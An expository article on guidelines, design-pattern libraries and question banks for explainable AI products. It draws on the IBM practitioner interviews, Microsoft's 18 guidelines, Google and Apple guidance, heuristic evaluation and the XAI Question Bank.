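# Guidelines and design-pattern libraries for explainable AI products: what practitioners need and whether they use them

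## What product teams need in order to explain an AI system

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the set of methods and design work that make an AI system's behaviour or outputs understandable to people. The field goes back to the expert systems of the early 1980s, and interest surged again when companies adopted deep neural networks, whose workings are opaque (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020, *Questioning the AI*). Most research since then has developed techniques for extracting an explanation from a model. A product team must also work out what a particular person wants to know about a particular output and fit the answer onto a screen.

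A case from Austria shows how different those two jobs can be. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer's credit as insufficient. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken EU data-protection law by not giving meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and a second court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the firm had to do in practice. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is not a concise and intelligible explanation. The firm has to describe which personal data it used, and how, in a way the customer can follow and challenge. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to state how far a change in the data would have changed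 the result.

The algorithm would have been a correct account of the decision, perhaps the most correct one available, but the customer wouldn't have learned from it whether to dispute a wrong address, pay off a debt or try another operator.

A common technical explanation is a feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to an output, but it can fall short of what users need. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine*, reports that clinicians accepted a decision-support system's advice more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with attributions from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Acceptance is an imperfect measure, because clinicians can also accept bad advice. Most of the cardiovascular clinicians interviewed for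 *Prescribing a dose of transparency* thought SHAP was excellent for a quick first overview and often sufficient, but they also wanted "what-if" explanations available for predictions that looked uncertain. The same chart can therefore be enough for a routine follow-up but too little for a hard case, and designers can't tell from the chart's mathematics which one the user is facing.

### The terms, on one example

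A local explanation describes why the system gave one output, such as the customer's refusal in the phone contract example. A global explanation describes how the model works overall, such as which kinds of data most affect its decisions across all applicants. Microsoft advises designers to mix the two as needed, and warns that an explanation's content and design significantly affect whether it helps people or distracts them.

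Acting on that warning usually falls to a user experience (UX) practitioner, a designer or researcher responsible for how people experience a product. Suppose the operator asks its UX practitioner to fix the refusal screen. Four kinds of published resource could help, each with a different purpose.

Microsoft has 18 guidelines, or general design rules, for AI products. Guideline 11 is "Make clear why the system did what it did." A designer can use it to see that a screen that refuses a customer without explanation is inadequate, but it doesn't specify what the explanation should include. Refused customers might ask which data the firm used, why their score fell short, what would reverse the decision, or how often the assessment is wrong. A team planning a single release will probably not answer all of these questions in it.

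A prioritisation framework is a stated method for deciding which of those needs the team meets first. The operator's team might, for example, score each question by how many refused customers ask it and how much harm follows if nobody answers, then build for the highest-scoring question first. Writing the method down lets a developer or a lawyer argue with the scores.

If the team settles on "why was I refused?", the designer then needs a form for the answer, which a design pattern can suggest. A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring design problem, given with the conditions for its use and its drawbacks. A pattern library is an organised collection of such patterns, usually with examples and sometimes with ready-made interface components. Microsoft's HAX Design Library, for example, includes *Pattern 11A*, "Local explanations". It files its patterns under the 18 guidelines,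 so a designer who has found a failing on Guideline 11 can go straight to possible remedies.

### The IBM interviews

Before 2020, researchers who studied the people building AI products had mostly talked to data scientists. Liao and colleagues turned to design practitioners, reasoning that designers tend to be the ones who match user needs to what is technically possible. They interviewed 20 UX and design practitioners at IBM, recruited through internal chat groups. Each had worked on the design of an AI product and knew its users well. The products included mature commercial platforms, systems still in testing and tools for IBM's own staff. The sample leaned towards analytics and decision support, in areas such as supply chains, medical imaging and sales inventory. Three participants led design teams across several products, and the researchers discussed with them the general state of explanation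 at the company.

Each interview took 45 to 60 minutes over video, with a shared online whiteboard. The practitioner chose a product, showed or described it, and explained whether, when and why its users needed to understand the AI. The practitioner then listed as many questions as possible that users would ask about it.

After practitioners had listed user questions freely, the researchers showed them a set of question cards based on the XAI Question Bank. The researchers had built the bank from the technical literature by working out which user questions existing XAI techniques could answer and sorting typical examples into nine categories. Nine cards took too long in pilot interviews, so the researchers merged closely related categories into six cards and added a blank one for anything the practitioner thought was missing. For each card, the practitioner said whether users had asked such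 questions and, if not, in what situation they might. Where time allowed, practitioners also sorted the cards by priority. Asking for the free list first was sensible because it let the researchers see which user questions the technical literature had no category for.

This produced about 1,000 minutes of recordings, from which the researchers extracted 607 passages relevant to explanation. One researcher coded the passages, discussing them often with the others, until 24 codes remained. The team then grouped the codes into themes.

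The interviews also give a rough picture of how much explanation IBM's products contained. About two thirds (68.8%) gave some description of the data or the algorithm, but only 37.5% explained individual decisions, which is the kind of explanation the phone customer was missing. Some products, including chatbots, did neither. The percentages fit 11 and 6 products out of 16, so one product more or less would change either figure by about six points.

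### Why users want explanations

The IBM practitioners described users with more practical aims than those emphasized in much of the technical literature, where explanation is meant to win people's trust by showing them how an opaque model works.

Users of decision-support tools mostly wanted help with the decision. When the AI's output surprised them or contradicted their own view, they needed grounds for judging it. Even when they agreed with it, the explanation could affect what they did next. For example, a designer of a supply-chain tool said that if the system predicts a late delivery because of the weather, users can do nothing about it. If the cause is small, a phone call may fix it, so "the reason is going to determine what their next action is". Some users also hoped that seeing the AI's reasons would counteract their own biases.

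People also wanted to know what the system was good for, whether to adopt it and, once they had, where it tends to fail. Liao and colleagues separate this aim from raising trust. The distinction matters to product teams, who usually worry that people trust their system too little and hope explanations will increase uptake. But a radiologist who learns that an imaging tool fails on certain cases should trust it less on those cases.

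Some users wanted to change their own behaviour to get more out of the AI. Clinicians wanted to know how a system extracted information from their notes so they could write notes it would process correctly. Users of a sales tool wanted to spend their time on the predictions most likely to be wrong. Others needed to see the system's assumptions so they could correct it. The practitioners also felt an ethical duty to explain.

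These aims call for different explanations, so Liao and colleagues argue that a team should establish the aim before picking a technique. Natural-resource analysts already reasoned by analogy, so similar past cases helped them more than an explanation of the algorithm's logic. A designer of a clinical tool reported that doctors disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it", because they already knew how to choose a treatment and wanted help with the evidence and the discussion around the choice.

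The refused phone customer doesn't fit any of these descriptions well. Nearly all the users in the interviews worked with an AI system and could overrule it, while the customer was subject to its decision and could only contest it or try to change it. A team building for people in that position shouldn't assume the IBM list of motives is complete.

### What stood in the way, and what the practitioners asked for

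Even a designer who knows what users want has to weigh it against the product's other goals, and the IBM practitioners named several that conflict with explanation. Companies want to protect proprietary data, and their lawyers and marketers may not want the algorithm exposed. Explanations also take up the user's time and attention. One practitioner, whose product served doctors, said that "not breaking their workflow is the most important factor to their happiness". An explanation can also reveal reasoning that looks wrong, outdated or oversimplified to users, which can discourage them from using a system that works well enough. A practitioner who had seen this happen called the product a "victim of trying to be too transparent".

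The conflict over secrecy has changed since 2020, at least for automated decisions that come under EU data-protection law. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company which believes the required information contains a trade secret must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law may not rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret. A legal department can still object to an explanation, but the authority or court now decides whether the objection holds. The ruling does not affect the conflict with workflow.

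Teams also faced two internal obstacles. Because of a gap in skills, designers and the colleagues they needed to persuade had trouble matching what would be right for the user with what the available tools and algorithms could do. Teams with a release schedule were also reluctant to spend the time and resources required. Both obstacles get worse when the explanation has to cover more than one model. A practitioner pointed out that users are often unsure about matters beyond the output itself, such as what to do with it and how to bring it into their other tools, and no single algorithm's explanation covers these.

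Asked what support they would like, the practitioners made three requests:

- general principles about what kinds of explanation a product should provide, in the form of heuristic guidelines that a team could design to or evaluate against;
- guidance for identifying the needs specific to a product, its users and its context, so that the team could prioritise its effort;
- guidance for creating solutions, with examples such as interface elements and design patterns, which they could use to explore options and to talk to developers and stakeholders.

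Much of what product teams need concerns working with colleagues. A designer can show an illustrated pattern to an engineer who doubts that a feature is feasible, or to a manager who doubts that it is worth a sprint. Guidelines alone did not meet these needs. Liao and colleagues noted that the 18 published usability guidelines advised designers to make clear why a system did what it did, but gave no actionable guidance on how.

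Similar complaints were still appearing five years later. *Development of a persuasive User Experience Research (UXR) Point of View* (2025) finds that Google's explainability guidelines offer sound general principles but no structured, step-by-step method for UX designers. There is also some evidence that patterns help with the kind of work the IBM practitioners described. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025), all 14 participants tried to turn abstract user needs into something concrete enough to design. Some turned the request "help me understand why the AI disagrees with me" into a comparison between the person's reasoning and the AI's. Five also went back through the patterns to check their sketches for things they had overlooked. The researchers had given participants the patterns, so the study shows how patterns can help designers who already have them, but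 not whether a busy team would look for them.

### What to explain and how to explain it

*Bringing Transparency Design into Practice* (Eiband, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) separates *what to explain*, the content of an explanation, from *how to explain*, its presentation through wording, graphics and placement. The practitioners' requests fit this division. Guidelines and help with ranking needs support decisions about content, while example interface elements and patterns support decisions about presentation.

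Eiband and colleagues studied this with a commercial product, the Freeletics Bodyweight Coach, a fitness app that computes a personal training plan each week. The app didn't show how it made the plans, so users guessed. Some believed human coaches were writing their plans and called customer service to ask those coaches for changes. When the algorithm scheduled short workouts for recovery, some users thought the plan was weak and did two or three days' training in one session, which risks overtraining and injury.

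To decide what to explain, the team first worked with the company's developers to describe the algorithm at a level a user could grasp. It then interviewed 14 users about how they thought the app worked. They guessed correctly that age, gender and past workout times might play a part, since the screens showed those. They didn't know that the plan followed a twelve-week cycle with recovery built in, or that the app used six months of workout times to place each person in a performance class. Users might not care about everything they misunderstood, so the team had 11 people sort 19 cards, each with a possible explanation in plain language, by interest and usefulness. Detailed explanations of the training cycle, the performance class, the workout times and the training focus ranked highest.

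After choosing the explanations, the team looked for places to fit them into the existing screens. It followed the company's style rules and built two clickable prototypes, which it tested with seven and nine users. Fifteen of the 16 users could then explain the training cycles correctly or nearly so, but several overlooked the buttons that led to more detail.

That result is a good reason to keep the two decisions apart. Users overlooked the buttons because of where they were placed, but a team that had treated the two decisions as one might have concluded that users had no interest in the detail. However, the test measured only what people understood from a prototype. The original problem was that people skipped their recovery, and a click-through session can't show whether they would now rest.

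The process also required eight people to meet weekly for six months, and Eiband and colleagues concede that not every company will want to make that effort. They chose a process over another set of guidelines because the existing advice was abstract, contradictory in places (some researchers recommended complete explanations, others only selected details), and ignored ordinary constraints such as small screens. They hoped that lessons from individual cases would eventually add up to general guidelines or design patterns. For a team with a release date, using patterns from other teams' six-month projects is much more attractive than running the process itself, provided the patterns transfer.

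### How far the 2020 findings reach

All 20 practitioners worked for IBM, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that design practice may differ elsewhere. They also acknowledge that they chose products for high-stakes tasks, where users probably need explanations more and the state of the art was probably more advanced. The share of products that explained individual decisions (37.5%) may therefore be higher than it was across the industry at the time. Only designers described the obstacles, and a data scientist might have described the skill gap differently.

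A more serious limit is that designers were speaking for users. The researchers state that they therefore cannot offer a complete analysis of user needs, and a later survey supports their caution. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 people who work on AI policy. Among builders, 53% felt that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of end-users. Builders also cared more than end-users about understanding how a system works, and less about whether its outputs are accurate. A product team that relies on its own view of what is missing will tend to see fewer gaps than its users do.

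The evidence conflicts on confidence indicators, which tell the user how certain the system is. The IBM practitioners repeatedly dismissed confidence scores as too hard for users to act on. In the 2026 survey, however, confidence was one of the features end-users most wanted and least often had, with a gap of 55 points on a 100-point scale between its importance and its availability. The practitioners may have misjudged their users, or people may want a confidence signal more from a system that writes free text than from one that produces a score. It is also easy to call something important in a questionnaire, and Smith and colleagues' respondents rated all 13 features as important, with averages of at least 3.97 out of 5. Users shown an actual "67% confident" label may well still not know what to do with it.

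The products have also changed. The IBM question cards were designed for models that take a known set of inputs and return a prediction, as in the credit assessment. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) argues that generative systems are harder to explain because they are open-ended, interactive and sensitive to context, so the explanation has to keep changing during the exchange. Users' requests have changed as well. For an ordinary, low-stakes chatbot question, 72% of Smith and colleagues' end-users put sources among the three features they would find most useful, and explanations and confidence were the other common choices. When the question concerned health, the share who chose a statement of what the system should and should not be used for rose from 12% to 44%.

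## Checking a product against general guidelines

The IBM practitioners wanted general principles to design to or check a product against. The usual check is a heuristic evaluation, in which evaluators compare an interface with a short list of guidelines, without testing users. Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich described the method in 1990, when most software responded to the same action the same way each time. AI products are often less consistent. A phone keyboard may suggest different words after an update, and two people may get different results from the same search. Under older guidelines, this inconsistency counts as a fault, which is one reason Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) drew up a new list for AI products in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*.

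### How to do a heuristic evaluation

A team needs a working feature or a detailed mock-up, a list of guidelines and a few people who didn't design the feature.

1. Choose one feature and the tasks people use it for. Route planning in a navigation app is about the right size, and the whole app is too much.
2. Find two or three evaluators. Nielsen considers that enough if they know both usability and the product.
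3. Show them each guideline with an example of a product that follows it and one that breaks it.
4. Have each evaluator go through the tasks alone and record, for every guideline, where the feature follows or breaks it, with a screenshot. Include some cases that the developers know the AI gets wrong, because the screens may look fine as long as the output is right.
5. Merge the lists, taking out duplicates and misreadings.
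6. Ask each evaluator to rate the severity of every problem before hearing the others' ratings. A common scale runs from 0 (not a problem) to 4 (fix before release). The rating should reflect how many users will meet the problem, what it will cost them and whether they can get round it.
7. Agree on fixes for the worst problems with someone who would have to build them.

The main argument for the method is that it is quick and inexpensive. Amershi and colleagues estimated that one person could check one feature against all 18 of their guidelines in about an hour, and they paid participants between $50 and $70 for it. Three evaluators could therefore check a feature and meet in less than a working day, whereas the Freeletics redesign involved six months of weekly meetings. A team can also use the method early, on a mock-up, when screens are easy to change. It doesn't require users, who may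 be hard to get. If a hospital can spare a surgeon for only one test session, evaluators should find basic problems, such as a screen with no explanation, before that session.

Some evaluators told Amershi and colleagues that they couldn't judge in a one-hour session whether a system updates itself cautiously, or whether it holds back when unsure. People also overlook problems that don't affect them. One evaluator found nothing in a voice assistant that could reinforce a social bias, while another pointed out that its default voice was female, which fitted a stereotype about secretaries. On the recording form, evaluators ticked "does not apply" in 73 cases when they meant that they couldn't find an example, and in another 20 when the product had broken the guideline. A separate box for "couldn't find an example" would have caught most of these errors.

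### How Microsoft made its 18 guidelines

The team, most of them at Microsoft, began with 168 recommendations from industry guidelines, public articles and scholarly papers. Three members sorted these into 35 concepts. They kept 20 and dropped those that were too vague to design for ("build trust"), too tied to one kind of product ("establish that the bot is not human") or true of any software ("display output effectively").

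Eleven team members then tested the 20 guidelines on 13 AI products and features. They merged guidelines that overlapped and dropped some that nobody could observe in an interface, such as advice to be especially conservative in the beginning. They also decided that each guideline should start with a verb, have about three to ten words, contain no conjunctions and come with one sentence of clarification. The ban on conjunctions is worth copying because an evaluator can't give a clear verdict on "allow efficient invocation, correction, and dismissal" if the product supports only two of the three. The team split that guideline into three. The list now had 18 guidelines.

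For the main test, the researchers recruited 49 practitioners through design mailing lists at a large software company. They chose 20 popular products, two in each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants. Each participant looked for examples of every guideline in one AI feature of a product they already knew. After cleaning, the researchers had 785 responses. The product followed the guideline in 313 of them, broke it in 277 and fell in between in 89. The guideline didn't apply in the other 106. Participants found examples of nearly every guideline in nearly every category. The team reworded nine guidelines in response to the results and asked 11 more experts to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for eight of the nine.

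The guidelines have been tested more than most design advice, which gives good reason to think they are relevant to consumer products. Tests with users are needed to find out whether people are better off when a product follows them.

Three of the 18 guidelines concern explanation. Guideline 1 is to make clear what the system can do, Guideline 2 how well it can do it, and Guideline 11 why it did what it did. Products did well on Guideline 1. One activity tracker, for instance, displayed all the metrics it recorded and explained how it tracked them. Violations clearly outnumbered successes on Guidelines 2 and 11. A music service followed Guideline 2 by using the hedge "we think you'll like", but a navigation app didn't indicate how accurate its arrival times were.

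Guideline 11 had one of the highest numbers of violations and one of the lowest numbers of "does not apply" ratings. Practitioners could imagine an explanation almost everywhere but often couldn't find one. One who was testing a shop's recommendations wrote, "I have no idea why this is being shown to me." Other products gave explanations that left out what the evaluator wanted to know. An email service, for example, listed the factors that affected whether it marked a message as important, but not whether they all counted equally. One navigation app called its route the best without giving the criterion, while another met the guideline by printing "Fastest Route" under its route.

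Those two words show that explaining an AI system doesn't always take a chart. The count of violations probably overstates the problem, though, because a practitioner filling in a form will notice missing explanations that wouldn't bother a driver on the way to work. Amershi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that explanations may matter less for low-stakes decisions, such as what to listen to, than in medicine or finance.

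### Microsoft, Google and Apple compared

Microsoft and Google published their guidelines in May 2019, and Apple followed in June. In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) counted 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 59 from Apple and 113 from Google. Only Microsoft had explained how it developed and tested its list. Google drew on its product teams and on academic research, which it cited, while Apple gave neither references nor data.

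Wright and colleagues split the guidelines from Apple, Google and Microsoft into single statements, sorted these into 12 categories and calculated the share of each company's advice in each category. Google's guidelines covered models and training data far more than the others did. Apple's focused more on smooth use, with more advice on preventing errors, showing the system's confidence and offering several options. Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned mental models, the ideas that users form about how a system works.

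The shares are a poor guide to how much each company cares about explanation, because they depend on how the guidelines were sorted. Microsoft's main guideline on the subject, "Make clear why the system did what it did", went into the category for expectations and mental models, so anyone who looked only at the explainability category would miss it. That category does include "Show contextually relevant information", which covers things like listing cinema times near the user. The text of the guidelines is a better basis for comparison.

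Microsoft's advice is the shortest. Guideline 11 is a title and one sentence, in which Microsoft asks designers to let the user "access an explanation of why the AI system behaved as it did".

*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter by Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR), aims to help users know when to trust a prediction and when to use their own judgement, so an explanation can succeed by lowering trust in a doubtful result. The chapter covers global and local explanations and gives several forms for each. For example, an app that identifies plants could name the features that made it choose poison oak, show its next-best guesses, display similar photos, or let the user change the lighting and try again. Google recommends partial explanations for most products, leaving out whatever is unknown, too complex or not useful to the user.

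How much to explain depends on the stakes. A commuter doesn't need to know how a navigation app calculates the arrival time, but someone driving to the airport may need to know that traffic data refreshes only once an hour. A phone camera that adjusts to the light needs no explanation. Google suggests that software used in criminal sentencing should come with an explanation complete enough for a third party to replicate the results. The person affected would also need a short, intelligible explanation, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

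Apple recommends "attributions", short phrases such as "Because you've read mysteries" that give the basis for a result without explaining how the model works. These differ from feature attributions such as SHAP's. If an attribution is too general, people feel that the app isn't treating them as individuals, and if it is too specific, they feel watched. An attribution should also state facts, as in "Because you've read nonfiction", rather than describe the reader's feelings, as in "Because you love nonfiction". Apple adds that attributions can help people understand a mistake by showing where a suggestion came from.

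Both companies are wary of showing confidence as a percentage. Apple points out that "97% match" next to a new song doesn't help anyone decide whether to play it. Google PAIR asks what a user should do differently at 87% certainty than at 85.8%, and advises teams to test whether showing confidence helps before choosing how to show it. High, medium and low may work better than a number, provided the screen makes clear what the user should do in each case.

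For the refused phone contract, the three sets of guidelines would lead to quite different screens. Almost any explanation the customer could open would satisfy Microsoft's guideline. A designer following Apple's might write "Because of your payment history". Under Google's chapter, the designer would have more reason to name the data and its source, because the stakes are high. Apple's advice works least well here, but its examples are book and app recommendations, for which it is the most practical of the three.

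All three companies have since added material. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page still lists the same 18 guidelines, now with the HAX Design Library and a workbook that helps teams decide which ones to apply. Google updated the PAIR *People + AI Guidebook* (2019) in May 2021 and added design patterns. *People-centered AI*, a 2024 session at Google's developer conference, presented advice on generative products from a newly updated guidebook. Apple has separate guidelines for generative AI, which its *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) lists among its resources for developers.

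International standards bodies are also working on the subject, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews their efforts alongside the company guidelines. The paper's own transparency principle calls for clear and concise explanations of a system's processes, inputs and outputs, which leaves a designer about as much to decide as Guideline 11 does.

### What academic research adds

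Researchers have also produced a great deal of advice. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed research on the screens and controls that present explanations to people. They found 80 papers that presented such an interface with clear design guidelines, and 10 more that offered only a framework.

Much of the advice recurs across types of AI model. Designers should fit the explanation to the user's expertise, avoid jargon, say how reliable the system is, and offer a summary with more detail available. The academic papers recommend more interaction than the companies do, such as letting users filter an explanation, ask what would happen if an input changed, and move between an overview and a single case. That may suit an analyst with plenty of time, but the IBM practitioner whose doctors cared most about an unbroken workflow could reasonably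 object. Many of the guidelines also each come from a single user study of the researchers' own interface, so agreement among 80 papers is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Few product teams will read 80 papers, so Cappuccio and colleagues built HERMES, a website that presents the guidelines as cards and filters them by six criteria, including application domain, user type and model type. In their example, a team building a tool to help clinicians diagnose cancer from scans enters "health", "neural network", "image classification" and "domain experts". HERMES suggests counterfactual explanations (which show what change in the input would have changed the output) or decision rules, presented in words and pictures. It also returns a guideline on providing contextual information, with a link to a paper showing how others did it.

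The link is probably the most useful part. "Provide contextual information" is hardly more specific than Microsoft's or Google's guidelines, and Cappuccio and colleagues acknowledge that many of their guidelines are still broad or generic. They haven't yet tested HERMES with the designers it is meant for.

### Guidelines for generative AI and agents

Most of the 2019 guidelines assume a system that selects something, such as a route, a song or an important email. With generative AI, the user describes a result and the system works out how to produce it. The same request can give a different answer the next day. IBM has written six principles for such products. According to syntaxstream's *39 Principles for Designing Human–AI Interaction*, they include designing for variability, co-creation and imperfection.

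Variability, co-creation and imperfection each give an evaluator something new to check. Because outputs vary, the interface should show users that a second attempt may give a different result, so that they don't assume one good answer will be repeated. Co-creation means that users need to see which parts of a result they can change and how. Designing for imperfection means making errors easy to find, for instance by linking a claim to the passage that supports it. Most end-users in the survey by Smith and colleagues also asked for sources.

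Guideline 11 is harder to check on a chatbot. A language model will give a reason for any answer when asked, so the product can seem to pass even when the reason has little to do with how the model arrived at the answer. An evaluator should check the answer against its sources and shouldn't give credit for fluent reasoning alone.

Amershi and colleagues wrote Guideline 11 for explanations given after a system has acted. That works for a film recommendation, but agents carry out tasks in several steps and may send messages or spend money. An explanation comes too late once an agent has emailed the wrong client. The *Artificial Intelligence* guidance from Shopware, which makes software for online shops, requires that merchants can review output before it takes effect, and that they can preview, edit and dismiss every suggestion. For an agent, much of the explanation has to be in the preview,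 which should show what the agent is about to do, to whose data, and whether the user can undo it.

In 2019, Microsoft's team discarded "establish that the bot is not human" because it seemed too specific for a general list. Now that so many products include a chatbot, PatternFly's *AI guidelines*, part of an open-source design system, include a similar general rule that designers should say when a product is using AI.

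### A worked example

Suppose a company adds an AI feature to its expenses tool. Employees photograph their receipts, and the system either pays the claim or holds it for a manager. The upload page displays "AI-powered claims". A held claim shows an amber label, "Flagged by AI: 82% risk", and a button marked "Resubmit". Three evaluators check the feature against the three explanation guidelines and average their severity ratings.

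| Guideline | Violation | Severity (0–4) | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What the system can do | The upload page doesn't mention that the AI can hold a payment. | 2.0 | Add: "We check receipts against the travel policy. We may hold a claim for your manager to review." |
| 2. How well it can do it | Employees can't tell what "82% risk" refers to, or how often the system holds a valid claim. | 2.3 | Remove the percentage. Say that many held claims turn out to be fine, if the records bear that out. |
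| 11. Why it did what it did | Nothing shows which receipt caused the hold, so employees resubmit the same claim. | 3.3 | Name the receipt and the problem: "Your hotel bill has no itemised breakdown." Add a button to upload one. |

The score of 3.3 is an average, and the evaluators disagreed. Two gave the missing reason a 4 because an employee may be hundreds of euros out of pocket and not know what to do. The third gave it a 2 because a manager will look at the claim anyway. The disagreement is worth ten minutes of discussion, and somebody should find out how long managers take to look at claims.

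The fix for Guideline 11 also assumes that the system's decision has a single identifiable cause. If the system applies written rules, it can show which rule the hotel bill broke. If it is a model trained on past fraud cases, there may be no single cause, in which case the sentence about the missing breakdown would be made up. The developers have to say which kind of system it is before anyone writes the text.

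### Where guidelines fail

All three evaluators in the example would agree that the hold screen needs to give a reason, but Guideline 11 doesn't specify which one, as with the refused phone customer. A screen that named the faulty receipt would satisfy the guideline even if nearly every employee was asking whether anyone suspected them of fraud.

Companies that adapt the general advice for their own designers can arrive at opposite rules. PatternFly tells designers to explain how AI makes decisions. Watermark's *core guidelines*, from another company's design system, tell them to describe what a feature helps the user do, "and not how it works". Watermark's rule suits a "Summarise" button, because people who click it rarely need to hear about the model. PatternFly's rule is better for someone whose claim is on hold, who needs to hear about the decision. A designer who has only one of these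 rules would apply it in both cases.

*Development of a persuasive User Experience Research (UXR) Point of View* tries to close this gap with a set of cards that explain the main kinds of explanation and how users ignore or misread them. The cards have so far been tried only on language models, so there is no evidence yet that they help designers make better choices. The models followed some cards well and others inconsistently.

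Designers also misread guidelines. In Microsoft's test, reviewers found 56 cases in which a participant had mistaken one guideline for another. That is just over one per person, with 18 guidelines each to judge. Thirteen of the cases involved the explanation guidelines, with participants confusing Guidelines 1 and 2 five times and Guidelines 1 and 11 eight times. Confusing 1 and 11 is more worrying, because a team that does so will write a welcome screen about what the product can do and believe it has explained the product's decisions. Even after Amershi and colleagues rewrote all three in parallel wording to bring out the differences, five of the 11 experts found Guidelines 1 and 2 hard to tell apart, and three had the same trouble with Guidelines 1 and 11.

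These figures leave out the problems that participants never noticed, since nobody knew how many each product contained. In older experiments on interface standards, the researchers knew the correct answers. Henrik Thovtrup and Jakob Nielsen reported in 1991 that 26 students who designed an interface to a two-page standard complied with only 71% of it. They also reported that developers at a company with its own standard found only 4 of 12 deviations in a sample system, and that three of the company's real products broke between 32% and 55% of the mandatory rules. A year earlier, Flavio de Souza and Nigel Bevan had found that designers working from a draft international standard for menus made mistakes and had trouble interpreting some of the rules.

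The standards in these studies dealt with conventional interfaces, and most of their rules were more exact than Guideline 11, "make clear why the system did what it did". If developers overlook two thirds of the deviations from rules like those, they probably wouldn't do much better with Guideline 11. The studies also suggest that examples help. Thovtrup and Nielsen saw designers rely heavily on the examples in the standard, and Linda Tetzlaff and David Schwartz concluded in 1991 that guidelines work best as a complement to toolkits and interactive examples. Microsoft and Google have attached examples and patterns to their guidelines.

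A defender of guidelines can reply that they are meant to help teams discuss a design, not to decide it for them. Amershi and colleagues hoped that people would share, refine and debate their guidelines, and Microsoft tells teams to go through its workbook together and decide which guidelines matter for their product. Google PAIR offers worksheets to "drive discussions" and suggests that teams brainstorm which results and explanations would leave users with too little or too much trust. Its *Guidebook Workshop Facilitator Guide* has teams design their explanations and then review them with user trust in mind.

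The reply answers the complaint about vagueness well. Guideline 11 is useful if it gets an engineer, a designer and a lawyer arguing about what a held claim should say, and a more exact rule might have ended that argument too soon. The reply is less convincing about misreading, because a team that mistakes Guideline 11 for Guideline 1 will have the wrong discussion and still be satisfied with it. Using separate evaluators offers some protection, since misreadings tend to come out when they merge their lists. The reply also doesn't work for a company that uses the guidelines as a checklist for approving releases, because the discussion ends once an item is ticked. Even a good discussion among colleagues can't establish which reason the employees want, so someone will have to ask them.

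## Finding out what a product's users want explained

An explanation need is something a particular user wants to understand about an AI system, such as what an employee wants to know about a held claim. Design researchers usually write these needs as questions, because a question shows what would count as an answer. The best-known list of these questions is the XAI Question Bank, which Liao and colleagues made for their 2020 interviews at IBM.

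### The XAI Question Bank

The bank has nine categories. The examples below come from the refused phone contract.

| Category | What the user wants to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What the model learned from | "Which past customers did the system learn from?" |
| Output | What the result means and what it is for | "What does a low rating stop me from doing?" |
| Performance | How often and where the system is wrong | "How often does it turn down people who would have paid?" |
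| How | How the model works overall | "What does it look at for every applicant?" |
| Why | Why this case got this result | "Why did you refuse me?" |
| Why not | Why this case didn't get another result | "Why did I get a refusal and not a smaller contract?" |
| What if | What a particular change would do | "What if I paid a deposit?" |
| How to be that | What would bring about a different result | "What do I have to change to get the contract?" |
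| How to still be this | What could change without affecting the result | "I got the contract. Could I miss a bill and keep my rating?" |

To build the bank, Liao and colleagues sorted existing explanation techniques by what a user would see, such as a description of the whole model, an account of one prediction, or a similar case, and matched each kind to the questions it answers. The How, Why, Why not and What if categories came from earlier research by Brian Lim and Anind Dey on devices that respond to their surroundings. Liao and colleagues added the two "How to" categories because some techniques answered questions that weren't on Lim and Dey's list. The Data, Output and Performance categories cover plain facts about a model.

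A list made this way contains the questions that researchers already knew how to answer. The IBM interviews tested it against questions that users had put to designers, or that designers expected from them. The researchers found 170 in the recordings. The categories covered 124 of these and missed 46. Of the 46, the researchers set aside 22 that made sense for only one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. They condensed the other 24 into five new questions under the heading "Others":

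- How will the system change over time?
- How can I improve it?
- Why does it use, or ignore, this piece of information?
- What does this technical term mean?
- What results have other people had with it?

The 124 questions also expanded the bank, because many took a form the researchers hadn't thought of. Under Output, for example, users most often wanted to know how to make the best use of a result.

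Existing techniques can't answer every question in the bank. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021) compared 43 of the bank's questions with 218 papers on explaining language-processing models. Sixteen of the questions concerned what a system doesn't do, such as why it chose one result over a similar one, but only three papers focused on the counterfactual explanations that would answer them. No technique gave a good answer to ten of the questions, mostly about a system's limits and usefulness. The papers date from 2015 to 2020, so the numbers are old. A team should still keep a question on its list when no technique answers it, since a sentence from the developers may be enough.

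The questions so far had come from researchers and designers. *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) compared the bank with questions that came up while people used a product. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an AI image-search tool, for their own research, and said aloud what they were thinking. The researchers didn't prompt them to talk about explanations. The recordings contained 11 questions that the bank lacked. Some were about the interface, such as what a button does. Others were about the results or the tool's background: which museum a painting came from, who had made the tool, whether it was learning from the user's searches, and why it showed certain pictures before anyone had typed anything.

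Sipos and colleagues argue that whether a team can meet a need, and how, shouldn't decide whether it counts as one. They therefore include questions about things like a button, which Liao and colleagues had left out and which could be said to belong in ordinary usability testing. Including them seems right for a product team, because an employee with a claim on hold doesn't sort questions by whether the model or the interface caused them.

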